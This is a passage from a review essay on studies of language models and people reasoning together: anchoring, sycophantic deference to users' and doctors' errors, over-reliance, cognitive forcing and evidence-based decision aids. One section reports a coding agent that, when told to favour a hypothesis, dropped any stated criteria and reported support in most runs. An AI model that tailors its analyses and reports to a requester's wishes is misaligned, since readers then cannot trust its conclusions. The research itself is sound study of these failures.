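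The two conditions also differed in how much the models knew, so this result doesn't by itself show that searching makes models prone to anchoring. A searching model had three actions. If it searched once and read both relevant documents, it had one witness on each side and little except their order to choose by. A model with all five documents could see that the right name led by three to two. Going with the first document in a tie is a much smaller mistake than ignoring a majority. Several models refused to choose, which is a reasonable response to a tie. GLM-5 did so in 89 percent of the searching trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67 percent. Xiao and Yu themselves warn that the two conditions are not equally difficult.

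The models also went wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 trials in which it opened the right document, but gave it in 43 percent of the others. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong name in 66 percent of trials even after opening the right document. Claude Opus 5's errors came from failing to look at the right document, while MiniMax M2.5 often failed to weigh what the document contained. Skitka tried to separate these two possibilities in people.

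A record of earlier work can also keep a model on the wrong track. Xiao and Yu gave nine of the models a record of ten search steps that led nowhere, or an equally long record of irrelevant steps. Eight of the nine were less likely to change strategy after the failed steps than after the irrelevant ones. The drop was 4 to 17 points for seven of them and 64 points for Qwen3-Next. Describing the steps as the model's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference, so the models do not seem to have been defending their own work. An analyst whose chatbot has been following a wrong approach may do better to start a new conversation than to ask it to think again.

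### Which hypotheses models leave out

A model that tests its hypotheses well still needs the right one among them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared the hypotheses of 26 models with those of working scientists. They extracted the puzzle and its background from each of 121,640 recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine. They gave the models only this information, and the models proposed as many hypotheses for each paper as its authors had.

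Authors and models rarely hypothesized that an expected effect does not exist. Authors did so in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so significantly less often. For 90.6 percent of the papers whose authors had proposed such a hypothesis, no model proposed one. The authors had an advantage because they could draw on experience and preliminary results, but giving the models a paper's full introduction or access to the web did not close the gap.

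Bao and colleagues suspect the cause is that published literature contains few findings of no effect. Training models to please users could also be the cause, but models without that training did not consistently propose more hypotheses of no effect. People seldom propose them either, so the omission will not affect most lists. It matters when the dull explanation is true, for example when a retailer's cash has varied as it does every year.

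The models were also poor at rejecting weak ideas. Bao and colleagues asked more than 5,000 scientists to rate hypotheses that models had written based on the scientists' own papers, and asked three models to rate them on the same nine-point scales. The scientists gave some ideas very low marks, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The correlation between the two sets of ratings never exceeded 0.35. Two of the models also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scientists rated only the model-written hypotheses, so there are no expert ratings to compare with that gap. Still, asking a model to rank its own suggestions looks like a weak check on them.

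### Whether models' hypotheses are as varied as people's

Researchers measure variety by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then measuring the distances between them. By this measure, Bao and colleagues found that models without a thinking mode produced hypotheses much like one another's. Hypotheses from models that reason before answering were about as varied as those from the human authors.

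Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues reached a different result in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (September 2026). They asked 25 models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students to predict which features of academic papers, such as the share of female authors, are associated with discussing racial or gender inequality, and to explain why. On average, two people's explanations were 2.2 times as far apart as two models'.

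The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Each paper in the first study had only one group of authors, so the comparison could not show how much people would differ from one another over the same puzzle. Li and colleagues gave everyone the same puzzle. Part of the gap they found between people and models may come from style, since the models wrote two to three times as many words, and long texts on one topic tend to overlap. But people's predictions, which involve no prose, were also 86 percent more varied than the models'.

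This variety helped when predictions were pooled. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance, individual people and models did about equally well at picking the main features that go with discussing race (0.41 and 0.42). When the researchers pooled each group's predictions, the people's score rose to 0.58 and the models' only to 0.48. Pooling helps when members of a group make different mistakes, which then cancel out. However, the human lead was statistically significant in only one of the four tasks. In another, which concerned combinations of features, individual models did about three times as well as individual people.

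Both the people and the models then received the real results and could revise their explanations. The models changed theirs 42 percent more than people did. People changed more when their predictions had been further off, but the size of a model's revision was almost unrelated to how wrong its prediction had been. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have been writing a new answer to a longer prompt rather than correcting an old one.

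Raters who did not know who had written each theory preferred the models' theories. A language model used as a rater gave higher marks to theories with more causal steps, although these theories predicted the results no better. If human readers respond the same way, a model's explanation may seem stronger than a colleague's only because it is more elaborate.

### Why users of one model can converge

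A language model can give each user a varied list of hypotheses and still reduce the variety its users consider as a group. Suppose that a hundred analysts working alone would each think of three explanations for a company's missing cash, and that together they would come up with forty different ones. If a chatbot gives them all the same varied list of ten and they stop there, each analyst considers more explanations than before, but the group considers only ten.

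Experiments on generating ideas are consistent with this. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on fiction writing and product design in which AI made individuals more creative but their output as a group less varied. In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues studied the timing of suggestions by asking 247 people, over two rounds, for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities. Some saw a few suggestions from GPT-4 at the start, some saw the same suggestions only in the second round, and some saw none.

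Experts rated the final ideas of people who saw suggestions early as the most creative. Those ideas averaged 6.01 out of 7 when the suggestions were labelled as AI, compared with 4.94 for people without AI. They also stayed closest to the AI's ideas, at an average distance of 0.59 compared with 0.84. People who saw the suggestions late fell in between on both measures. Originality, which the experts scored separately from novelty and usefulness, did not differ significantly between the groups.

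Fan and colleagues measured how close people came to the AI's suggestions, not how close they came to each other. But if everyone moves towards the same few suggestions, they are likely to end up closer to one another too. The benefit of waiting is less certain than it looks, because the late group had only one round to use the suggestions and the early group had two.

Users can also narrow a varied list by what they pick from it. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work. They also gave more than twice as much weight to a hypothesis's chance of being true as to its novelty. These preferences are sensible for one scientist with a limited budget, but a whole field that shares them will concentrate on the same safe topics.

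There are indirect signs of this in the literature. Bao and colleagues examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that reported no null results had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Medical papers also became more alike in topic, after briefly becoming more varied. The researchers did not know which authors had used AI, and much else changed in those years.

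### Variety of method, and conclusions made to order

Analysts can test the same hypothesis in different ways. In a "many-analyst" study, the organisers give independent teams the same data and hypothesis and compare what they do. In one such study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

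In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave that task to two AI agents that write and run their own code. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each did the whole analysis 20 times from scratch. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly in line with the human teams'.

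The researchers conclude that Codex matched the human teams in variety and that Claude Code exceeded them. For Codex, this is true of the number of models but not of how much they differed. Two Codex models typically shared 70 percent of all the choices that went into either one, compared with about 45 percent for human teams and for Claude Code. Both agents also drew on a narrower range of countries than people did.

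More worryingly, the instructions changed Claude Code's conclusions much more than its estimates. With neutral instructions, it concluded in 2 of 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19 to 26 percent. Codex's conclusions changed little, with 3 runs supporting the hypothesis under neutral instructions and 5 under the others.

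Under the new instruction, Claude Code seldom lowered its standards openly and more often stopped setting any. Of its 20 plans, 12 did not say what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs went on to find support. Someone who reads only an agent's conclusion would miss this. A simple precaution is to have the agent write down, before it sees any results, what would count for and against the hypothesis.

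Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets with two Claude 4.5 models and two Qwen3 models. Runs with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. An analyst who runs such an agent once sees only one of the possible results and can't tell how much they vary.

The instructions given to agents shifted the whole spread of their results. The share of runs that found support for the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told that it was implausible and agents urged to look for support. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to seek support, but the shift remained among the runs it passed. Merely telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.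 In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, telling agents that they were researchers who believed the hypothesis had no clear effect on their conclusions.

### How models repeat their users' mistakes

A user's belief can do more damage when it names a specific answer and the model has to find the evidence. In another part of their study, Xiao and Yu had a user suggest a wrong name, say they were unsure and ask the model to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were as accurate as they were without the suggestion. The six other models with usable results lost between 15 and 44 points of accuracy.

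The two GPT-5.6 models lost the most, mainly because they retrieved less of the contrary evidence. At least one of them tended to put the suggested name in its searches, and a keyword search favours documents that contain that name. This may be bias or just a poor choice of search terms, and a better search engine might reduce the harm. Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary documents but often did not open them. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 generally opened them and still did worse.

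Telling the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis had mixed results. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened hardly any more documents that contradicted its hypothesis. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of these documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. A list of the sources a model consulted is therefore poor evidence that it took them into account.

Doctors' mistakes spread to models in the same way. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. The models first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then received the case again with a doctor's reasoning and instructions to do their own analysis.

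When the doctor's list left out the true diagnosis, the models included it less often. The drop averaged 5.4 points and ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The misleading notes also recommended tests and treatments that could harm the patient. On average, the models repeated 58 percent of the mildly harmful steps and 32 percent of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs.

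One remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 percent and kept 73 percent of the helpful ones. Part of the drop comes from how the steps were counted, since the 32 percent includes steps that appeared in only one of the 20 runs, which a doctor who asked once would probably not have seen.

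A simpler remedy was to put a sentence before the doctor's reasoning saying that the doctor was not confident in it, to tell the model that the doctor was inexperienced, or to do both. The researchers tested this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had included the true diagnosis in 75.5 percent of runs on its own and in 65.1 percent after misleading notes, and each of the three wordings closed that gap. The share of mildly harmful steps that the three models repeated in most runs fell from 23 to 3 percent on average, but the share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7 to 2.9 percent.

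The same wording did not remove the benefit when the doctor's reasoning was good, so doctors could use it without knowing whether they were right. But a model can benefit from good reasoning just by copying the correct diagnosis from the doctor's list. Expressing doubt also doesn't always prevent a model from adopting a user's mistake. The users in Xiao and Yu's experiment said they were unsure, and most of the models still adopted their mistakes.

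After the models had settled on a diagnosis, Lopez and colleagues also argued for a different one. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the argument was for the correct diagnosis, but it also switched 97 percent of the time when it was right and the argument was for a plausible wrong one. Leaving aside cases where both sides are wrong, a switch is therefore almost no evidence that the doctor arguing with GPT-4o is right, since it multiplies the odds by only 100/97, or about 1.03.

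GPT-5 without reasoning gave way 86 percent of the time when it was wrong and 46 percent when it was right, a ratio of about 1.9. With reasoning, the figures fell to about 27 and 6 percent. The researchers describe the reasoning versions as dogmatic, and these versions did stick to most of their mistakes. But the ratio rose to about 4, so when the model did give way to a doctor, that was stronger evidence that it had been wrong.

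For models that are easily swayed by a doctor's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own list before telling it what the doctor thinks. This keeps the doctor's opinion from influencing the model's list, but the doctor may still anchor on that list. A doctor could avoid both problems by writing down a list first, keeping it out of the prompt and comparing the two lists afterwards.

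## Laboratory experiments in which the model gives one answer

Most AI tools require less effort than comparing two lists. The tool usually proposes one answer, which the person accepts, edits or rejects. This is called recommendation-driven support. The main alternative, hypothesis-driven support, gives the person evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one.

### Whether people and AI do better together

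*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better, which is the loss Collins pointed to.

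People working with the AI scored below the better partner only when that partner was the AI. When people were better than the AI, its help raised their scores by 0.46. When the AI was better, its help raised their scores by 0.74, but they still scored 0.54 below the AI alone because they sometimes overruled it.

One team of researchers ran two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, while people classifying pictures of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with it. People with the AI outscored the AI alone only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong, and the scores fit this. People judging the reviews would have reached 73 percent by always agreeing with the AI,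 so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every hundred pictures.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations performed 0.27 worse than the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference, although researchers had worked extensively on both.

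The average loss may be slightly overstated. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance determines which one scores higher in a given experiment, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average doesn't reliably predict how any particular tool will perform. It is more useful to separate the results by whether the person or the AI is stronger, and this distinction has become more important since 2023. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, more combinations will do worse than the AI alone.

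### How well people check an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, as people now do in many offices. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and the AI's figure, which the worker marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

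Every worker saw ten tables. The AI's first three answers were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Four of the next seven answers were wrong for everyone. If people anchored on their first impression of the AI, those who had seen three correct answers should have missed more of the later mistakes. They did not, and the two groups did not differ meaningfully on any other measure of performance. This is weaker evidence against anchoring than it seems, because workers who failed to notice the early mistakes would not have formed a bad impression of the AI.

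Half of the workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to supply a figure rejected fewer answers and missed more of the AI's mistakes, which the paper's abstract treats as a sign of disengagement. But they also rejected fewer right answers, so rejecting more of an AI's answers does not necessarily mean checking them better. The workers who had to supply figures were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 percent compared with 66, though the researchers found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for who the workers were and how long they took.

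Both scores are low, given that four of the seven answers were wrong and someone who rejected everything would have scored 57 percent. Lack of knowledge explains much of the poor performance. Workers caught 82 percent of the mistakes in writing a figure, such as confusing two digits, and about 77 percent of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the mistakes that broke one of the task's rules about which figures counted. Only 21 percent of workers accepted one of the AI's correct answers that took specialist knowledge to confirm. A warning about automation bias would not have helped someone who did not understand the rule. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect.

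Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes and scored higher. Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes a week before the task, but only for 1,230 of the workers. The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how often this AI was wrong. Four of its seven answers were mistakes, so workers inclined to reject its answers were more likely to be right than wrong in doing so. With a tool that is wrong one time in ten, the same workers would risk rejecting nine correct answers for every mistake they might catch.

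Since everyone saw the AI's answers, the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better by reading the tables on their own.

### When the AI gives reasons

The reasons a language model gives for an answer could help people spot a bad answer or make it more convincing. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with 228 evaluators at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The evaluators screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care, deciding which should go on to the next round. They worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4, or with a verdict and GPT-4's written reasons for it.

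With either form of AI help, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Giving reasons did not change how often they followed GPT-4 when it recommended a pass, or when it recommended a fail on factual grounds that they could check. When it recommended a fail on grounds that were a matter of opinion, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. This held for people who worked with MIT Solve as well as for outside volunteers, so familiarity with this kind of screening did not prevent it.

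It would be reasonable to follow an AI's verdicts more often when it gives reasons if verdicts with reasons tended to be better. The researchers tested this by comparing evaluators' decisions with an expert panel's. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* did not settle the question, but a conference version of the work, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and found that both groups with AI matched the experts more often than evaluators without it. Those who saw reasons followed the AI more often than those who saw only the verdict, but they matched the experts no more often. If the extra agreement with GPT-4 brought no extra accuracy, the reasons must have persuaded people of wrong verdicts about as often as right ones, since each changed decision either created or removed a match with the experts.

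A 2026 version of the paper reached a harsher conclusion. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that verdicts improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The main harm was that evaluators who read GPT-4's reasons for a rejection were especially likely to go along with it, and they turned down substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced. In a first round of screening, rejecting a good proposal is a worse mistake than advancing a weak one, because only the weak one will be reviewed again.

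The reasons seem to have had little overall effect on agreement. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version, evaluators agreed with GPT-4's verdict in 54 percent of cases when they could not see it, and in about 75 percent when they could, with or without reasons. Most of the increase in agreement therefore came from seeing the verdict. The reasons mattered because they increased agreement on rejections and questions of opinion.

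The accuracy measure is also less reliable than in the emissions study. Nobody knows which of the 48 proposals would have succeeded, so a decision counts as "wrong" if four experts disagreed with it, and experts can also be wrong about unusual ideas.

Lane and colleagues also recorded how evaluators used the mouse. Those who clicked more while considering a factual rejection were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had seen GPT-4's reasons. They may have read closely and found flaws in the argument. Alternatively, some may have disagreed with the rejection from the start and looked for reasons to overrule it, which would be confirmation bias in favour of their own first view.

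Similar results appear in medicine. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which family doctors and laypeople assessed medical images. In some situations, adding explanations to an AI's recommendation did more harm than good.

One reason may be that a language model's explanation doesn't record how it reached its verdict. Lane and colleagues point out that the model produces both by generating likely text. A model that has given a wrong verdict can therefore write a fluent case for it. Someone who finds the case convincing has learned only that the verdict is easy to defend, and many wrong verdicts are easy to defend.

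### Whether a chatbot reduces classic biases

People are biased without AI too, and a chatbot might warn them about anchoring. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested this on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no chatbot. A second could use one that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send it at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but with a chatbot instructed to ask questions that would help them reflect and not to give answers.

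Each scenario came in two versions, which differed in a detail that should have made little or no difference:

- For anchoring, people estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day, after seeing either 100 or 50,000 as a number "generated at random".
- For sunk costs, they had paid either 30 or 300 pounds or dollars, which they could not get back, for a hotel meeting room. They then learned that a better room was available free.
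- For outcome bias, they were taxi drivers who had taken the more reliable of two routes, and their passenger had either caught or missed a flight.
- For the decoy effect, they chose between a cheap and an expensive magazine subscription, with or without a third option that was plainly worse than the expensive one and cost the same.

The table shows how far the detail shifted people's answers. The first row gives the shift in the median estimate, and the other rows give the percentage-point shift in the share of people choosing an option.

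| Bias | No chatbot | Optional chatbot | Required chatbot | Chatbot that only asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 24,000 births | 10,000 | 800 to 2,000, depending on the analysis | 20,000 |
| Sunk costs | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Anchoring almost disappeared among people who had to use a chatbot that could give its own best guess. BIT's main analysis implies that their median estimates were roughly 9,000 after the low number and 10,000 after the high one. The correct figure, about 9,900 births a day, is easy to look up, so many of them probably just replaced a useless anchor with the chatbot's good one rather than reasoning better. The chatbot that only asked questions left most of the anchoring in place.

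In the decoy scenario, where the chatbot's advice was poor, people who had to consult it showed a decoy effect three times as large as people who had no chatbot. In BIT's own tests, when there were only two subscriptions, the chatbot could describe the expensive one as a pricing trick, which pushed people towards the cheap one. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly explain that it was there to make the expensive subscription look good, but still recommend that subscription as the logical choice, passing on the bias it had just identified.

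People also did not learn to avoid these biases. When BIT later took the chatbot away and gave everyone new scenarios involving sunk costs and a decoy, the groups showed no significant differences.

Uneven dropout seriously weakens all of these comparisons. Of the people who started without a chatbot, 94 percent finished, compared with 70 percent of those who had to use the ordinary version and 65 percent of those who had to use the version that asked questions. The people who left differed from those who stayed, for example in age and income. BIT calculated that if the missing people had given the answers least favourable to its findings, some of the effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse.

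### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), compared people whose AI was accurate with people whose AI was faulty, whereas BIT did not control whether its chatbot gave good advice. Shaw and Nave's three experiments involved more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

People did much better with the accurate AI than with the faulty one. The effect size (Cohen's *h*) was 0.81, which corresponds to, for example, 70 percent correct answers with the accurate AI and 31 percent with the faulty one. People accepted 80 percent of the AI's wrong answers, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when they had just made a mistake.

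The second experiment put people under time pressure, and the third paid them for each right answer and told them how they were doing. Neither change removed the pattern, according to the abstract of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. An accurate AI offset some of the harm from time pressure and added to the benefit of being paid, while a faulty AI lowered accuracy under all conditions. Along with the failed bonuses in the emissions study, this suggests that people seldom miss an AI's mistakes for lack of motivation.

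Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But following wrong advice can be sensible, as Collins argued, and someone may accept the AI's answer only after thinking hard about a problem and failing to solve it. Those who deferred most in these experiments trusted AI more, liked effortful thinking less and scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Trust in AI and a dislike of effortful thinking fit the idea of surrender, but lower fluid intelligence is equally consistent with sensible reliance on advice, because someone who is likely to get a problem wrong has more reason to rely on help.

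The rise in confidence is harder to justify. If people had simply judged the AI more likely to be right than they were, they should have been less confident in its answer whenever their own reasoning led to a different one.

These results look like the opposite of those from the face-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, where people gave an AI's advice too little weight. One likely reason is that the people judging faces had to state their own estimate before they saw the AI's, so they had a view to defend. A person who turns to a chatbot in the middle of a problem may not have one yet. The AI in the face experiment also gave only a short verdict, which gives people less reason to change their minds than a chatbot's reply does. These explanations are still guesses, because no experiment has yet varied both factors on the same task with the same people.

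### Making people think first

Designers use the term cognitive forcing for features, like those Miller reviewed, that make people think before they see or accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, pauses before a final diagnosis, and rules that doctors must name an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in 2021. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), this reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. But the most effective designs were often the ones people found most frustrating or complex. That is a practical problem because people can usually choose a different tool.

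Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to the plans that many AI tools now write before a long task, which let the user check the tool's interpretation of the request. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready to use, one group answered short questions about what the plan took for granted, and a second answered short questions about how the result would change if the AI altered a key step. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered none.

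The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Yet people thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its users would have picked the less effective one. Asking both sets of questions may have been useless or even harmful, which resembles the earlier finding on hindsight bias that asking people for ten alternatives worked less well than asking for two.

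It is uncertain why the questions about assumptions worked better. One possibility is that the flaw in a plan is often a hidden assumption. Someone can imagine changing one step while still taking the rest of the plan for granted.

Extra effort can also backfire if only one of the options requires it. In the emissions study, the workers who had to type in a figure did so only when they disagreed with the AI, which gave them a reason to agree. Many real systems have the same flaw. For example, a loan officer who must justify overruling an AI, but not following it, can save time by following it. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a more balanced design, in which students received eight AI suggestions on their own proposals, four sound and four flawed. One group had to write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, so neither choice was less work.

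A balanced design still takes users longer. In BIT's experiment, the typical participant finished in about six minutes without a chatbot and in nearly ten when required to use either chatbot, partly because the replies took a few seconds to appear. About a third of those required to use a chatbot gave up. They were volunteers in a short online survey, and professionals such as radiologists or auditors cannot leave so easily. But professionals can click through a prompt without reading it, which looks like compliance in the records.

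The benefits of cognitive forcing are also uneven. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that in research by Buçinca and colleagues, people who already tended to reason things through gained the most. It describes a similar pattern in a Beijing Normal University study of 1,000 students who used ChatGPT. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who disliked effortful thinking were the most likely to accept whatever the AI gave them, so the people who most need cognitive forcing may benefit least from it.

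## Laboratory experiments in which the model presents rival hypotheses

Cognitive forcing makes people think harder about an AI's answer, but the tool still gives reasons for only that answer. In 2023, Miller argued instead for hypothesis-driven support, in which the person chooses which hypotheses to see evidence on. Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you which decision seems right to them, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the reasons for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked more than a hundred people at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

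Miller illustrates the idea with a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

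Presenting rival hypotheses is meant to help people test their ideas, which is different from keeping an open mind. Miller cites research by Rudolph on trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who did best settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept all options open did little better.

Miller intends this kind of support for important, infrequent decisions, where someone is accountable and has time to explore. For decisions made in bulk, recommendations may work better. Miller also concedes that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too. A shortlist is also still a suggestion, and if the tool leaves out the right diagnosis, a doctor may never ask about it.

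### Weight of evidence

To build such a tool, designers need a measure of how strongly each fact counts for or against each hypothesis. One such measure, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, is the weight of evidence:

weight of *x* for *h* = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

The top of the fraction is the chance of seeing the fact *x* if the hypothesis *h* is true, and the bottom is the chance of seeing it if *h* is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. With logarithms to base 2, each positive unit doubles the odds of *h* and each negative unit halves them.

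The retailer's profit rose while its cash fell. If extra stock, late-paying customers and early booking of sales are equally likely causes, and nothing else could explain the figures, the odds on extra stock are 1:2. The analyst then finds that unpaid bills have grown faster than sales. We assume the chance of this finding is 80 percent if customers are paying late or managers are booking sales early, and 10 percent if the cause is extra stock. The ratio for extra stock is 0.10 to 0.80, or one eighth, so the weight is −3. The odds on extra stock halve three times, from 1:2 to 1:16.

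For early booking, "not *h*" is a mixture of the other two explanations, which together give the fact a 45 percent chance. The ratio is 0.80 to 0.45, and the weight is only 0.8. But if nobody has thought of late-paying customers, extra stock is the only rival, so the ratio becomes 0.80 to 0.10 and the weight rises to 3. The same unpaid bills now look like strong evidence that managers are manipulating the accounts. The weight of evidence depends on which rivals are on the list, so a tool with a short list can present an accurate calculation that badly misleads.

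A tool can add up the weights of several facts if each one adds new information. Suppose it also counted how long customers take to pay, which is largely the same fact as the unpaid bills, and gave that a weight of −3 as well. The odds against extra stock would rise from 16 to 1 to 128 to 1 with almost no new information. The same double counting misled radiologists when they combined an AI's reading of an X-ray with their own.

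### The house-price experiments

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI* (explainable AI), built a tool on this principle and tested it against two alternatives. They asked 302 online workers whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and construction quality. A simple statistical model supplied a prediction and the weights of evidence.

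One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they had to work out which price the evidence referred to. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of the twelve, and did not tell the participants this.

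The table shows over-reliance and under-reliance, measured by whether people's answers matched the model's prediction, even if they had not seen that prediction. It also gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Lower scores are better.

| What people saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
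| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The third group had the best Brier score and took no longer than the others. The second and third groups both over-relied much less than the first because the prediction was hidden from them. The third group also saw evidence about rival prices, which the second did not, but this did not lower over-reliance further. It did reduce the damage from hiding the prediction, because people who could compare all three prices agreed with the model's correct predictions far more often than people who had to guess what the evidence meant.

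All three groups scored worse than 0.25, which is what someone would have scored by giving each of their own answers a 50 percent chance of being right. The scores were poor mostly because the experiment used a model that was wrong half the time.

The model's error rate also favoured the third group. Compared with people who saw the prediction, they went along with wrong predictions 21 percentage points less often and right ones 7 points less often. That helps overall when half of the predictions are wrong. If these rates stayed the same with a better model, and if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price (a generous assumption), the third group's advantage in correct answers would disappear once the model was right about 76 percent of the time. With a more accurate model, a plain recommendation would do better.

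Le and colleagues then gave the same houses to 95 new people and asked them to explain each answer. They ran this as a separate experiment because explaining an answer makes people think harder about it. For ten of the twelve houses, people who saw the evidence for all three prices were the most likely to base their answers on that evidence. Some of them noticed that the evidence supported two prices about equally, which someone who sees only one prediction cannot do.

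One house had sold for a high price, although all the evidence supported "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium". The evidence weights came from the same model that makes the predictions, so when the model misjudges a house, its evidence is misleading too.

### A test that found no gain

Later that year, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from hypothesis-driven support, which Miller calls "evaluative AI". In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each individual, including age, education and whether the person worked part-time. They could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates.

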